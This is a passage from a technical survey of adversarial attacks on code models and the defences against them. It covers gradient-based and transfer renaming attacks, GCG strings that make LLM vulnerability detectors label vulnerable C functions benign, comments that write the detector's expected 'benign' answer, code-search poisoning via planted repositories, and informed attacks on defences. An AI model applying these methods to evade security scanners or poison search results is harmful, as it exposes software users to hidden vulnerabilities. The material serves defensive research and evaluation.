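Tian and colleagues asked four programmers to rate 450 edited programs for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The edits by CODA and ALERT averaged about 4.5, while CARROT's averaged 2.94. The raters didn't know which attack had produced which program, but they saw the changes highlighted, so the scores don't show whether a reviewer would notice the edits unprompted. Still, comparing success rates alone puts ALERT at a disadvantage, because it can't use names like `scsqbhj`, which an unrestricted attack can.

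In a 2025 benchmark, *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues measured how much this restriction reduces attack success. They ran several searches against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, once with names suggested by a language model and once with random strings. The table shows the success rates averaged over the three models.

| Task | Greedy, suggested names | Greedy, random strings | Genetic, suggested names | Genetic, random strings |
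|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 52.07% | 50.61% | 59.65% | 63.59% |
| Clone detection | 15.16% | 3.72% | 16.82% | 5.64% |
| Classification by problem solved | 52.15% | 58.98% | 55.99% | 72.54% |
| Vulnerability detection | 61.19% | 69.41% | 64.66% | 71.12% |
| Average | 45.14% | 45.68% | 49.28% | 53.22% |

On average, the greedy search did as well with random strings as with suggested names, but the results varied widely between tasks. Random strings rarely worked against clone detectors, where suggested names succeeded three to four times as often. On classification and vulnerability detection, random strings worked better, perhaps because the model relies on meaningful names for those tasks and the strings remove them.

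None of the searches in the benchmark uses gradients. One of them, RNNS, tries a set of replacement names on each variable to find the variables that matter most, then searches greedily. With suggested names, RNNS succeeded 45.76% of the time, almost the same as the plain greedy search, and used about as many queries. The genetic algorithm succeeded 49.28% of the time but used 6.2 times as many queries as the greedy search. Picking names at random, without any search, succeeded 26.19% of the time with about one thirtieth of the greedy search's queries.

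The choice of candidate names can matter as much as the choice of attack. On CodeBERT, Wen and colleagues raised ALERT's success rate on the classification task from 60.47% to 70.21% by giving it different candidate names, chosen by how little they changed the whole program's embedding.

Short lists also reduce the number of queries that gradients can save. The benchmark keeps 30 suggested names for each variable, so a program with five variables has 150 possible single renamings. An attacker can try them all with one query each and learn the exact effect of each. Ranking them by gradient could still save most of those queries, but the saving is far smaller than with 50,000 renamings, and the ranking is only an estimate. Gradients save the most queries when the vocabulary is unrestricted, but unrestricted vocabularies also produce the strangest names.

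### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The table shows how far each comparison isolates the effect of a gradient.

| Comparison | Which side used gradients? | Same kinds of edit? | Same candidate names? | Same budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP against random names, Yefet and colleagues | DAMP | yes | yes | same number of names tested |
| Repeated tokens against gradient renaming, *STRATA* | gradient renaming | both rename, but with five tokens against one | no | no |
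| GraphCodeAttack against CARROT, Nguyen and colleagues | neither | no, dead code against renaming | no | same limit on steps, but GraphCodeAttack also probes the model beforehand |
| CODA against CARROT, Tian and colleagues | CARROT, if at all | no, CODA also rewrites loops, branches and arithmetic | no | each attack ran with its own settings |
| Greedy against genetic search, Wen and colleagues | neither | yes | yes, within each list | no |

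A better test would use one search and change only how it orders the candidate names. The search could be CARROT's hill climber, with names ordered at random, by Yefet's frequency table, by embedding length or by gradient. Every version would attack the same trained model on the same correctly classified programs, using the same list of names, limit on tokens per name and naturalness filter. Results with and without the filter would be reported separately, since the gradient probably matters more without it.

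Comparisons between attacks should control for the information each attack uses, as well as the edits it can make. CODA and the frequency table use the training data, but a gradient attack could use it too, for example by ranking only names from the runner-up class. Unless CODA is compared with such an attack, a win for CODA can't show whether training data is a better guide than a gradient or only a useful addition to one.

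The budget should include everything the attack computes, including runs on auxiliary models such as the one CODA uses to measure similarity. Suppose the random and gradient versions each get the equivalent of 100 forward passes. The random version can test 100 names. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the gradient version can test 90 names, in five rounds of one backward pass and 18 names each. The attacker might prefer to measure the budget in seconds for long programs or large models, and in queries for a hosted model.

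Success rates after 10, 100 and 1,000 runs would be more informative than a single figure, because an attack that leads after 10 runs may lose its lead by 1,000. The calculation for code2vec suggests that random names could catch up in this way. The lead should last longer on models such as GGNN, where names that work are rare.

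## Attacks when the target's gradients are unavailable

A company that sells a vulnerability scanner can keep the model on its own servers and return only verdicts. An attacker then can't compute the model's gradients, but may be able to edit a program using a different model's gradients and hope that the edited program fools both models.

### How realistic white-box access is

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) calls white-box attacks "not very practical" because leading models such as ChatGPT are increasingly closed. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) calls these attacks "fundamentally inapplicable" to closed models. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) considers gradient-based optimization infeasible on modern large language models and instead uses a language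 model to search for code patterns that deceive these models.

Attackers can't compute gradients for closed models, but many code models have public weights. Three of the code-search models in Wang and colleagues' experiments have permissive licences: CodeT5+ (BSD), OASIS (MIT) and Nomic-embed-code (Apache 2.0).

Public weights may also have become more useful to attackers in the last few years. Older defect detectors were usually fine-tuned from pre-trained networks, and the fine-tuned weights often stayed private. An instruction-tuned language model can look for vulnerabilities with only a prompt. If a company uses an open model this way, an attacker who knows which one can download the same weights and only has to guess the prompt.

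Du and colleagues warn that query-only attacks on closed, paid models may become extremely expensive or even infeasible because they need so many queries. Their attack, BeamAttack, averaged 1,690 queries across 18 experiments, and ALERT averaged 1,920. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses a greedy renaming search that tries every candidate for every remaining identifier in each round, so five identifiers with 30 candidates each can require up to 450 runs.

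Du and colleagues also object that white-box attacks tend to be specific to one model. Experimental results have varied a lot on whether the edited programs are specific in this way.

### Borrowing another model's gradients

The attacker computes the gradients on a surrogate, which can be a published model or an imitation that the attacker trains on the target's outputs.

The surrogate's first-order estimates don't transfer exactly to the target, because the target has different embeddings and gradients. The attack can still work if the names that score well on the surrogate also tend to raise the target's loss.

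Yang and colleagues classify these attacks by the surrogate's training data, which can be the same as the target's, from the same domain, or from a different domain. In one attack on authorship attribution that they describe, the success rate peaked when the two training sets overlapped by 90%, so more overlap isn't always better.

Another attack on authorship attribution keeps searching after its first success on the surrogate, then submits the program with the highest surrogate loss. This is sensible because a program that barely fools the surrogate may fail against a slightly different target.

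An attacker without the target's gradients needs adversarial programs that transfer between models, so that a program that fools one also fools another. An edit can also transfer between programs. For example, the same new name might work in many different methods. This saves work, because the attacker can reuse the result of one search.

### DAMP's examples rarely transferred

Yefet and colleagues found a few edits that transferred between programs. When they added the unused declaration `int introsorter = 0;` to several methods, code2vec predicted "sort" for each with a probability of 100%. Before the edit, it had predicted "reverseArray" (77.34%) for one of these methods and "indexOf" (86.99%) for another, which finds an object's position in a list.

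Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so this is probably a learned association like the one between `upperhexdigits` and "escape", but strong enough to outweigh the rest of the method. Yefet and colleagues compare the declaration to an adversarial patch, an image fragment that makes a classifier give the same answer regardless of the rest of the picture. Apart from a few such cases, they found that adversarial examples generally did not transfer between programs.

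"Adversarial Examples for Models of Code" also found no significant evidence of transfer between models trained on the same dataset, such as from GNN-FiLM to GGNN. The paper doesn't report a transfer rate or the number of programs tried, and it leaves open whether adversarial examples for code can transfer. DAMP seldom fooled GNN-FiLM itself, so there may have been few adversarial programs to test on GGNN.

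### Transfer in code search

Wang and colleagues' attack of August 2026 transfers much better. The attacker plants code in a public repository and wants a search engine to return it for a particular query, such as "fastest way to load data". The search model turns the query and each piece of code into embeddings and ranks the code by similarity to the query.

The attack scores each replacement token by the first-order estimate summed over the old token's occurrences, here for the rise in similarity. It then adds a query-word term, which rewards a token $t'$ for resembling a word in the query $Q$:

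$$0.1 \max_{q \in Q} E_q \cdot E_{t'}$$ The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the version with the highest similarity on the surrogate, or the original if nothing helped.

Wang and colleagues require names to be consistent and distinct and the syntax tree to keep its shape, but these requirements don't guarantee that the rest of a project still works. Their example renames the function `write_fits` to `load_fast`, which would break any code elsewhere that calls `write_fits`. This matters less to someone planting new code, because nothing calls it yet.

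That example raised the similarity from 0.26 to 0.68 on the surrogate, CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger. The next table gives average gains on a 100-point scale over 10,000 query-code pairs in each language, with CodeT5+ as the surrogate. The gap is how much higher each model normally scores the correct code than irrelevant code.

| Evaluated model | Gain, Python | Gap, Python | Gain, C++ | Gap, C++ |
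|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 38.86 | 33.55 | 26.60 | 27.11 |
| OASIS | 18.15 | 21.40 | 13.10 | 31.19 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.25 | 39.82 | 24.66 | 48.27 |
| Voyage-code-3 (closed) | 27.13 | 33.60 | 13.96 | 33.85 |

On the three targets, the attack closed 81–99% of the average gap in Python and 41–51% in C++. The attacker also didn't need the exact wording of the query, since the average gain on Voyage-code-3 was still 25.23 for paraphrases of the Python queries.

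Access to the target's weights doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. Wang and colleagues found that CodeT5+'s gradients were more useful for attacking OASIS than OASIS's own, which produced a gain of only 13.68 in Python and 9.21 in C++.

#### Effect on search results

Wang and colleagues report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), in which a query scores 100 if the correct code ranks first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. When they replaced 10% of the irrelevant Python snippets with adversarial ones, Voyage-code-3's MRR fell from 87.06 to 9.52. But the dataset had 500 snippets, so about 50 adversarial snippets were aimed at each query.

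In a second test, closer to a real search engine, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 snippets, with one adversarial snippet aimed at each query. MRR fell by 11.9 points on OASIS and 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code, roughly equivalent to the correct code moving from first to second place for five or six of the 20 queries. The share of queries with the correct code in the top five did not change on either model. Even this test helped the attacker somewhat, because each adversarial snippet was the best of 50 according to CodeT5+.

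#### How much of the effect comes from gradients

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with one component removed at a time. They measured similarity on the Python pairs and tested two closed language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model had to choose from a list of candidates the function that matched a description. Two of the wrong candidates were adversarial. The accuracies are averages over five programming languages, calculated from the published results.

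| Version of the attack | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on Nomic-embed-code | GPT-5.4-mini accuracy | Gemini-3.1-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 38.86 | 39.25 | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Without the gradient | 30.91 | 35.35 | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Without the query-word term | 30.93 | 22.68 | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Without the naming-style filter | 39.48 | 39.95 | 90.4% | 91.4% |

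Without the gradient, the attack often just puts words from the query into the identifiers, which amounts to keyword stuffing. This alone achieves 80% of the full attack's gain on CodeT5+ and 90% on Nomic-embed-code. It also causes more than 60% of the full attack's accuracy loss on both language models.

The attack computes its gradient on CodeT5+. The gradient adds about 8 points of similarity on that model, but only 4 on Nomic-embed-code. The query-word term adds about 8 points on CodeT5+ and nearly 17 on Nomic-embed-code, so much of the full attack's transfer comes from the query words. The gradient also transfers to some extent, since the attack without the query-word term still raises similarity on Nomic-embed-code by 22.68 points.

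The naming-style filter hardly affects the similarity scores but makes a large difference to the results on the language models. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to incoherent identifiers, which are less likely to mislead the language models.

### One string for many programs and models

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, attack language models that label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or benign. They search for a single string $\sigma$ that an attacker can reuse in many functions and on many models. Their objective is the average over ten vulnerable functions:

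$$\frac{1}{10} \sum_{x} \left[ \log p_\theta(\text{benign} \mid x_\sigma) - \log p_\theta(\text{vulnerable} \mid x_\sigma) \right]$$

where $x_\sigma$ is function $x$ with the string inserted. Yefet and colleagues searched for an edit to one program and then checked whether it worked in others, whereas Sun and colleagues build reuse into the search.

They use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. In each of up to 500 steps, it uses gradients to shortlist 128 replacement tokens, creates 256 altered strings, runs the model on them and keeps the best.

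The string can replace an identifier's name, or it can go in a comment, an unused macro, an inactive `#ifdef` block or a branch that never runs. Limiting the characters in the string keeps each version syntactically valid. When Sun and colleagues compiled 1,434 edited functions, the four kinds of insertion never caused a failure, but renaming broke 9.1% of the functions because of name collisions.

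The table shows how often the attack changed the detector's label from "vulnerable" to "benign". The rates exclude any of the 5,000 vulnerable functions that the detector had already missed before the attack. The transferred strings come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Detector | Renaming, transferred | Renaming, own gradients | Comment, transferred | Comment, own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.94% | 92.60% | 91.53% | not reported |
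| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.66% | 43.49% | 64.50% | 42.01% |
| CodeAstra (7B) | 4.72% | 85.41% | 78.60% | 63.06% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.31% | 16.27% | 4.00% | 69.59% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 31.09% | not possible | 65.48% | not possible |
| GPT-5-mini (closed) | 10.62% | not possible | 18.34% | not possible |

Renaming attacks can succeed much more often when they use the target's own gradients. On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the success rate was 26.94% with names transferred from another model and 92.60% with the target's gradients. Random renaming succeeded 7–30% of the time, depending on the detector, so the transferred names had little or no clear advantage over random ones.

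Computing the string for this model took about 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Sun and colleagues consider this prohibitive for most adversaries, which seems too optimistic because an attacker can rent such a processor and the string works on many functions.

For comments, however, strings from the surrogate did better than strings computed on the target when the target was Llama 3.1 or CodeAstra. Sun and colleagues suspect that some searches on the target got stuck in poor local optima. Most of the results come from a single run, and the variation can be large. Over three sets of ten functions, renaming with Llama 3.1's own gradients averaged 31.1%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. The advantage the table shows for this method over transfer may therefore be noise for Llama 3.1.

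#### Several attempts on a closed model

An attacker can also submit several versions of a function, each with a different kind of edit. With all five kinds, at least one version fooled GPT-4o on 87% of the functions it had flagged, and GPT-5-mini on 44.04%. If the five attempts were independent, the success rates in the table and those for the other three edits would combine to 97% and 66%. Some functions evidently stay flagged in every version, so extra attempts help less than the individual rates suggest.

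A larger surrogate helped only a little against GPT-5-mini. Names optimized on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fooled it 13.4% of the time, compared with 10.62% for those from the 14B model. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the target, names from surrogates with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights fooled it only 6–7% of the time. In code search, by contrast, attacks from CodeT5+, which has only 110 million weights, transferred well to much larger models.

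#### Reasons for caution

In comments, the GCG string succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random tokens of the same length. Gradients may not explain all of this gap, because GCG also tests up to 128,000 strings before choosing one. A fair baseline would give random search the same number of tests on the surrogate.

Writing the desired "benign" answer in a comment, in the detector's expected output format, was much simpler and worked about as well, succeeding 55–99% of the time. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness because it exploits the output format rather than the model's understanding of code, but the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to get past the detector.

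Some of the detectors were also poor before the attack. CodeAstra flagged 69.08% of the vulnerable functions, but also 70% of the harmless ones in a separate sample of 500. GPT-4o flagged 46% of the vulnerable functions and 36.2% of the harmless ones. The attacks show that these models' answers are easy to change, but an attacker gains little by fooling a detector that hardly distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code.

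### Why transfer might work now

Even DAMP transfers in code search. Programs that Wang and colleagues optimized on OASIS with an adapted version of DAMP gained 10.8 points on CodeT5+, 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code and 12.7 on Voyage-code-3. Each gain was slightly or clearly larger than the gain on OASIS itself. A new attack method therefore can't be the only reason these results differ from Yefet's. The explanations below are hypotheses.

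The models may have learned the same associations from overlapping pretraining data. Wang and colleagues suggest this but can't confirm it, because details about the training data are public for only a few of the models. Shared data can't be enough on its own to make attacks transfer, since Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between graph networks trained on the same dataset. That dataset came from only 29 projects, though, which may have made the two networks more likely to learn different quirks.

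Shared tokenizers could also help attacks transfer. OASIS and Voyage-code-3 use the same tokenizer, and Nomic-embed-code's is nearly identical. Gains on OASIS correlate more strongly with gains on Voyage-code-3 and Nomic-embed-code (0.88 and 0.85 in Python) than with gains on CodeT5+ (0.76). But CodeT5+ has a much smaller vocabulary and still works well as a surrogate, so a shared tokenizer isn't necessary.

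Part of the difference may come from how the studies count success. In code search, any rise in similarity counts as a gain, even if the ranking stays the same, whereas in a classification task an edit counts only if it changes the label. Yefet and colleagues might have found partial transfer if they had measured probabilities. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues also count changed labels, and some of their strings transfer very well.

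The meaning of the names could also matter. A name such as `load_fast` has a similar meaning for any model trained on human-written code, while the effect of `scsqbhj` may depend on the quirks of one network. The strong effect of query words fits this explanation. The GCG strings fit it less well, since many look unnatural but still work on several models.

A direct test would use the same pair of pretrained models, the same programs and the same gradient attack for both code search and classification. If the edits transferred equally well in both tasks when measured by changes in score, the counting method would be the more likely explanation; if they transferred only in search, the task would be.

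## Using gradient attacks to train and test defences

Even if a company hides its vulnerability scanner's weights from attackers, its own developers have them and can run gradient attacks on the model. They can then train the model on the adversarial programs they find, or use those programs to test another defence.

### Training on the worst edit

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the programs as written. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has edited each program as harmfully as the rules allow:

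$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} J(\theta, q(x), y)\right]$$

The $k$-adversary, which may apply $k$ transformations in a row, solves the inner maximization problem. The worst edit can change whenever the model's weights change, so the attack has to run repeatedly during training.

With images, a few gradient steps on the pixels solve the inner problem well enough, and they run on the same graphics processor as the training. With code, an external tool has to edit the syntax tree and convert the result into tokens or tree paths before the model can process it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on 150,000 programs per dataset. Trying all eight of their transformations on each program would take 1.2 million tree edits per pass through the data, and trying all sequences of five would take about 4.9 billion.

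They generated all the program sketches before training, because a sketch (the edited program with its new names still blank) doesn't depend on the model's weights. The best names for the blanks do depend on the weights, so the gradient step that chooses them stayed inside the training loop. They also trained with $k = 1$, which needs eight sketches per program.

Two further shortcuts make the inner maximum less exact. First, the attack chooses new tokens only once per pass for seq2seq and once every two passes for code2seq, so the model mostly trains against tokens chosen for slightly older weights. Second, it picks one transformation for a whole batch. Suppose a batch has two programs. Try-catch wrapping gives losses of 3.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second, while adding a print statement gives 1.0 and 2.5. Using the worst edit for each program would give a total loss of 5.5, but the shortcut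 applies try-catch to both and gets 4.0.

The training loss gives the original programs a weight of 0.4 and the edited ones 0.6. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose this balance by grid search because adversarial training often makes a model worse on unedited inputs.

### From one edit to five

The next table compares four ways of training, with F1 scores averaged over the four datasets. Data augmentation adds one randomly transformed copy of each program. The last two methods search for the worst transformation, one filling the hole with a random token and the other with a token chosen using the gradient.

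| Model | Training | No attack | Gradient attack, $k=1$ | Gradient attack, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Normal | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| seq2seq | Data augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, random tokens | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, gradient tokens | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Normal | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| code2seq | Data augmentation | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
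| code2seq | Adversarial, random tokens | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| code2seq | Adversarial, gradient tokens | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

Training against single edits also helped against sequences of five edits. The adversarially trained seq2seq models kept 76% of their score under the longer attack, while the normally trained ones kept 36%. The attack sampled only ten sequences per program, so a more thorough attack would lower both figures.

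On seq2seq, random tokens account for 10.5 of the 13.9 points gained at $k = 1$, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on gradients. On code2seq, the gain is much smaller, and random tokens and gradients each contribute about half of it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq is harder to protect because a single edit can change many of the tree paths it takes as input.

The seq2seq models also improved by almost six points on unedited programs, whereas adversarial training usually lowers scores on unedited inputs. Random tokens gave the same improvement, so gradients can't be the reason. The improvement on unedited programs also means that part of the higher score under attack comes from a better model overall.

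The test attacks used the same eight transformations as the training and filled holes in the same way. A model that has learned to ignore a strange exception name in a try-catch statement may still be easy to fool by reordering conditions.

### A weak attack trains a weak defence

Srikant and colleagues trained seq2seq against two attacks. The weaker is their version of Ramakrishnan's attack, which edits a random site. The stronger is alternating optimization with smoothing, which also chooses the site. These are the success rates per output token when the attacker may edit one site.

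| Training | Random-site attack | Alternating | Alternating, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Against the random-site attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Against the smoothed alternating attack | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

The strongest attack's success rate falls from 30.25% to 19.11% when the model is trained on the weaker attack, and to 13.75% when it is trained on the strongest attack itself. The table has no scores for unedited programs, so it doesn't show whether this training reduced accuracy on them.

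Training against the random-site attack weakened that attack by less than two points. The training mainly removed the advantage that careful optimization had given the attacker. After either kind of training, all three attacks did about equally well. The models may have lost their most exploitable weaknesses, or their gradients may have become less useful to an attacker, a possibility discussed below.

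A weak training attack can also make the finished model look safer than it is. In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) worked with 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants in a programming competition. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked code search.) They defended against a query-only attack that searches a tree of possible edit sequences. The attack takes minutes per program, which is too slow for training, so for training they reduced the search depth from 25 to 5 and the number of trial runs at each node from 50 to 10.

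After ten passes, their LSTM identified the right author about 60% of the time against this reduced attack and 25.1% of the time against the full attack. Even with the reduced attack, training took more than 20 days on a machine with 72 processor cores.

### What DAMP's defences cost

Yefet and colleagues tested several defences for code2vec against their own attack, DAMP. The robustness columns give the share of correct predictions that an untargeted attack failed to change.

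| Defence | F1 without attack | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to an unused declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00% | 22.83% |
| Remove variable names at test time only | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Remove variable names in training and testing | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.73% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 99.33% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 31.07% |
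| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.66 | 6.56% | 31.13% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | 98.00 | 3.18% | 20.01% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 98.99 | 2.61% | 19.64% |

The F1 scores cover only methods that the original model named correctly, so retrained models get no credit for correctly naming methods that the original got wrong. The model with 100,000 names loses a point even though it has no defence. Adversarial training may therefore lower performance by less than the five points in the table.

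Replacing every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol makes the model completely robust to renaming, because there is no name left to attack. This lowers F1 by about 10 points if the model is trained on code with the names replaced, and by 20 if it isn't. An attacker could still change the loops and conditions.

Adversarial training used one step of DAMP to choose an edit to each program, then added the loss on the edited copy to the ordinary loss. This made training about three times slower. The defence worked almost perfectly against unused declarations but much less well against renaming, possibly because a model can ignore unused variables without predicting less accurately, whereas the names of real variables often help it predict correctly.

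Adversarial fine-tuning, a single extra pass over edited programs only, did far worse on both measures. Smaller vocabularies gave almost no protection against renaming, and the two largest of them left the model slightly easier to fool than before. They were expected to help because frequent names appear often enough in training for the model to learn stable embeddings for them.

#### An attacker who didn't know about the detector

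Outlier detection looks for the variable whose embedding $e_z$ is furthest from the average embedding $\bar{e}_{-z}$ of the other names and constants in the method:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left\| \bar{e}_{-z} - e_z \right\|$$

If the distance exceeds 2.7, the defence replaces that variable with the "unknown" symbol. Yefet and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data. A lower threshold would make the model more robust but less accurate. The method needs no retraining, and it reduced the success rate of targeted renaming, averaged over the ten target names, from 38.5% to 9.7%, compared with 7.2% for adversarial training.

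The protection varies a lot between targets. For `mergeFrom`, robustness rose from 10.39% to 99.98%, but for `load` it rose only from 55.65% to 60.27%. The names that make the model predict `load` probably fit into ordinary methods well enough to get past the defence.

Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker has access to the model but not the detector. An attacker who knew the detector's rule could compute its distance measure for every candidate name and try only those below 2.7. The detector also masks at most one variable per method, so an attacker allowed two edits could rename one variable and declare an unused one with an even stranger name. The detector would then mask the unused variable and leave the harmful name in place. The experiment included neither attack, so the 74.35% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

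### Declining to answer and reading less of the program

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev found that adversarial training alone did little for models that predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript. Across five networks, it raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about one point. They attribute this to the networks reading the whole program, which means an edit anywhere can affect every prediction.

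They added two other components. The first lets the model abstain. The network computes a confidence score $g(x)$ along with its prediction, and answers only if $g(x) \geq h$ for some threshold $h$. Learning when to abstain is easier than learning the right answer for every case.

The second removes parts of the input. To predict what type `parseInt(hex, radix)` returns, a model needs only the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments. If the network can't read the name `hex`, an attacker gains nothing by renaming it to `color`. The method represents the program as a graph and uses gradients to decide what to keep:

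1. Score each node by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its embedding, $\|\nabla_{e_i} J\|_1$.
2. Find the smallest set of edge types that still connects the important nodes to the place of the prediction.
3. Delete all other edges, train adversarially on the smaller graphs, and repeat until the graphs stop shrinking.

The method decides whether to keep an edge using only the edge's type and the kinds of nodes it connects. If it also used names, an attacker could change which edges it deletes by renaming a variable.

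A single model trained this way predicts types only for the easy cases. The method writes those types into the program, trains another model on the remaining cases, and repeats the process. A final model that never abstains predicts the types that are left.

| Type predictor (a GGNN) | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 86.7% | 52.1% |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 57.9% |
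| All components, always answers | 87.7% | 67.0% |

When the models may abstain, their robustness approaches 100%, but this measure counts abstaining as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. The best version, a graph transformer with 99.98% robustness, abstained on about 70% of the unedited cases. It gave a correct answer that held under every attempted edit on only about 26% of all cases.

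An attacker could also make the model abstain on a tenth of the cases it had answered correctly. This is harmless in a tool that suggests types. In a scanner, the harm depends on whether code the model abstains on goes to a human reviewer or straight into the project.

Bielik and Vechev estimated robustness with a search of up to 1,300 rounds that didn't use gradients, so a better-guided attack might have found more failures. Srikant and colleagues add that pruning suits predictions that depend on a small part of the program, but would be hard to extend to naming a function, which requires reading the whole function.

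### Normalizing programs before prediction

Normalization removes the attacker's choice between equivalent ways of writing a program. If the defender converts every `for` loop to a `while` loop before the program reaches the model, switching between the two has no effect. Wang and colleagues train and test their authorship models only on normalized programs.

One argument for normalization treats programs as points in a graph and links two programs when one of the attacker's edits turns one into the other. A model is robust on a connected group of programs exactly when it gives the whole group the same label. A normalizer that maps each group to one representative guarantees this for any model, including random forests, which have no gradients.

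Finding the exact representative could require enumerating a very large group, so the practical version simplifies the program step by step. It counts features such as `for` loops, C-style arrays and unused functions, applies edits that lower the total, and stops when no such edit remains. Each edit lowers the count by at least one, so a program with 12 such features needs at most 12 edits.

The attack has 42 kinds of edit, and the normalizer covers 35 of them:

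| Edit | Neutralized? |
|---|---|
| Switch between `for` and `while`, split conditions | yes |
| Switch between C and C++ input, output, strings and arrays | yes |
| Change number types, write `true` as 1 | yes |
| Remove unused functions or global variables | yes |
| Move a function's body into the code that calls it | no, because other files may call the function |
| Rename variables and functions to imitate another author | no, because names carry too much of the evidence |

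The normalizer therefore doesn't protect against renaming, the edit that most gradient attacks use. A defender could also normalize names, for example to `v1` and `v2`, but that would be much like removing them, which lowered code2vec's score by about 10 points.

The normalized program never runs, so the normalizer, unlike an attacker, doesn't have to preserve the program's behaviour. It replaces all integer types with `long long`, which could change what some programs compute. This does no harm in authorship attribution, but it might make a vulnerability detector miss that a value could overflow an `int`.

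Normalization lowered the LSTM's accuracy on unedited files from 88.4% to 78.7%, because it erases stylistic habits that help identify the author. The loss would probably be smaller in tasks where style matters less. Normalizing the dataset took less than 12 hours.

### When a failed gradient attack proves nothing

A defence can spoil an attacker's gradients without making the model any harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite a warning about it by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner from outside research on code, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

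The earlier toy model with `total`, `sum` and `tmp` predicts the correct label whenever its score $s$ is positive. Suppose a developer multiplies $s$ by 20. The model's predictions stay the same, so renaming `total` to `tmp` still produces the wrong label. But the score for `total` rises from 2 to 40, which is high enough for rounding to make the gradient zero for every name. With a vocabulary of 100,000 names, DAMP would then have no ranking to follow and would usually fail. The developer could report a large gain in robustness even though the same renamings still fool the model.

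An attacker also can't differentiate through steps that run before the model, such as outlier detection and normalization, because they involve yes-or-no decisions with no useful derivative. The attacker can still run these steps first and then compute the model's gradient with respect to their output.

Adversarial training can cause masking too. If the training attack takes one gradient step and tests one name, a model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust to harmful names or by changing the shape of the loss so that the gradient points to harmless ones. Testing the model with the same attack doesn't show which of these happened.

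Ramakrishnan and colleagues also attacked the trained models with random tokens, which allows a partial check. If the gradients had become useless, random tokens would do as much damage as the gradient attack. On seq2seq, the gradient attack still lowered the average F1 by 1.7 points more than the random one, compared with 6.3 before adversarial training. On code2seq, the gap shrank from 5.4 points to 2.3. So the gradients still carry some information, but the smaller gap fits either explanation. Testing a few hundred random tokens per hole would distinguish the two explanations better, because that attack doesn't depend on gradients.

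### Testing with an informed attacker

Wang and colleagues tested their normalizer against two attacks. The full attack could use all 42 edits but didn't account for the normalizer. The informed attack started from the normalized program and used only the seven edits that the normalizer leaves alone. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy.

| Attack | Normal training | Adversarial training | Normalization |
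|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| The 35 neutralized edits | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| All 42 edits | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Informed, seven edits | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

Against normalization, the attacker with seven edits did far more damage than the one with 42, although the 42 include those seven. The uninformed search presumably tried mostly changes that the normalizer then undid. The last row shows that normalization still beats adversarial training, but that half of the predictions are wrong. Without that row, normalization would seem to make the attack almost useless.

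An informed attack looks different for each defence:

| Defence | What an informed attacker would try |
|---|---|
| Outlier detection | names below the threshold, or a decoy |
| Removing variable names | edits to loops, conditions and other structure |
| Abstention | edits that make the model abstain, if unanswered cases pass |
| Normalization | the remaining edits, with gradients computed on the normalized program |
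| Adversarial training | a longer search, and edits that were not in the training set |

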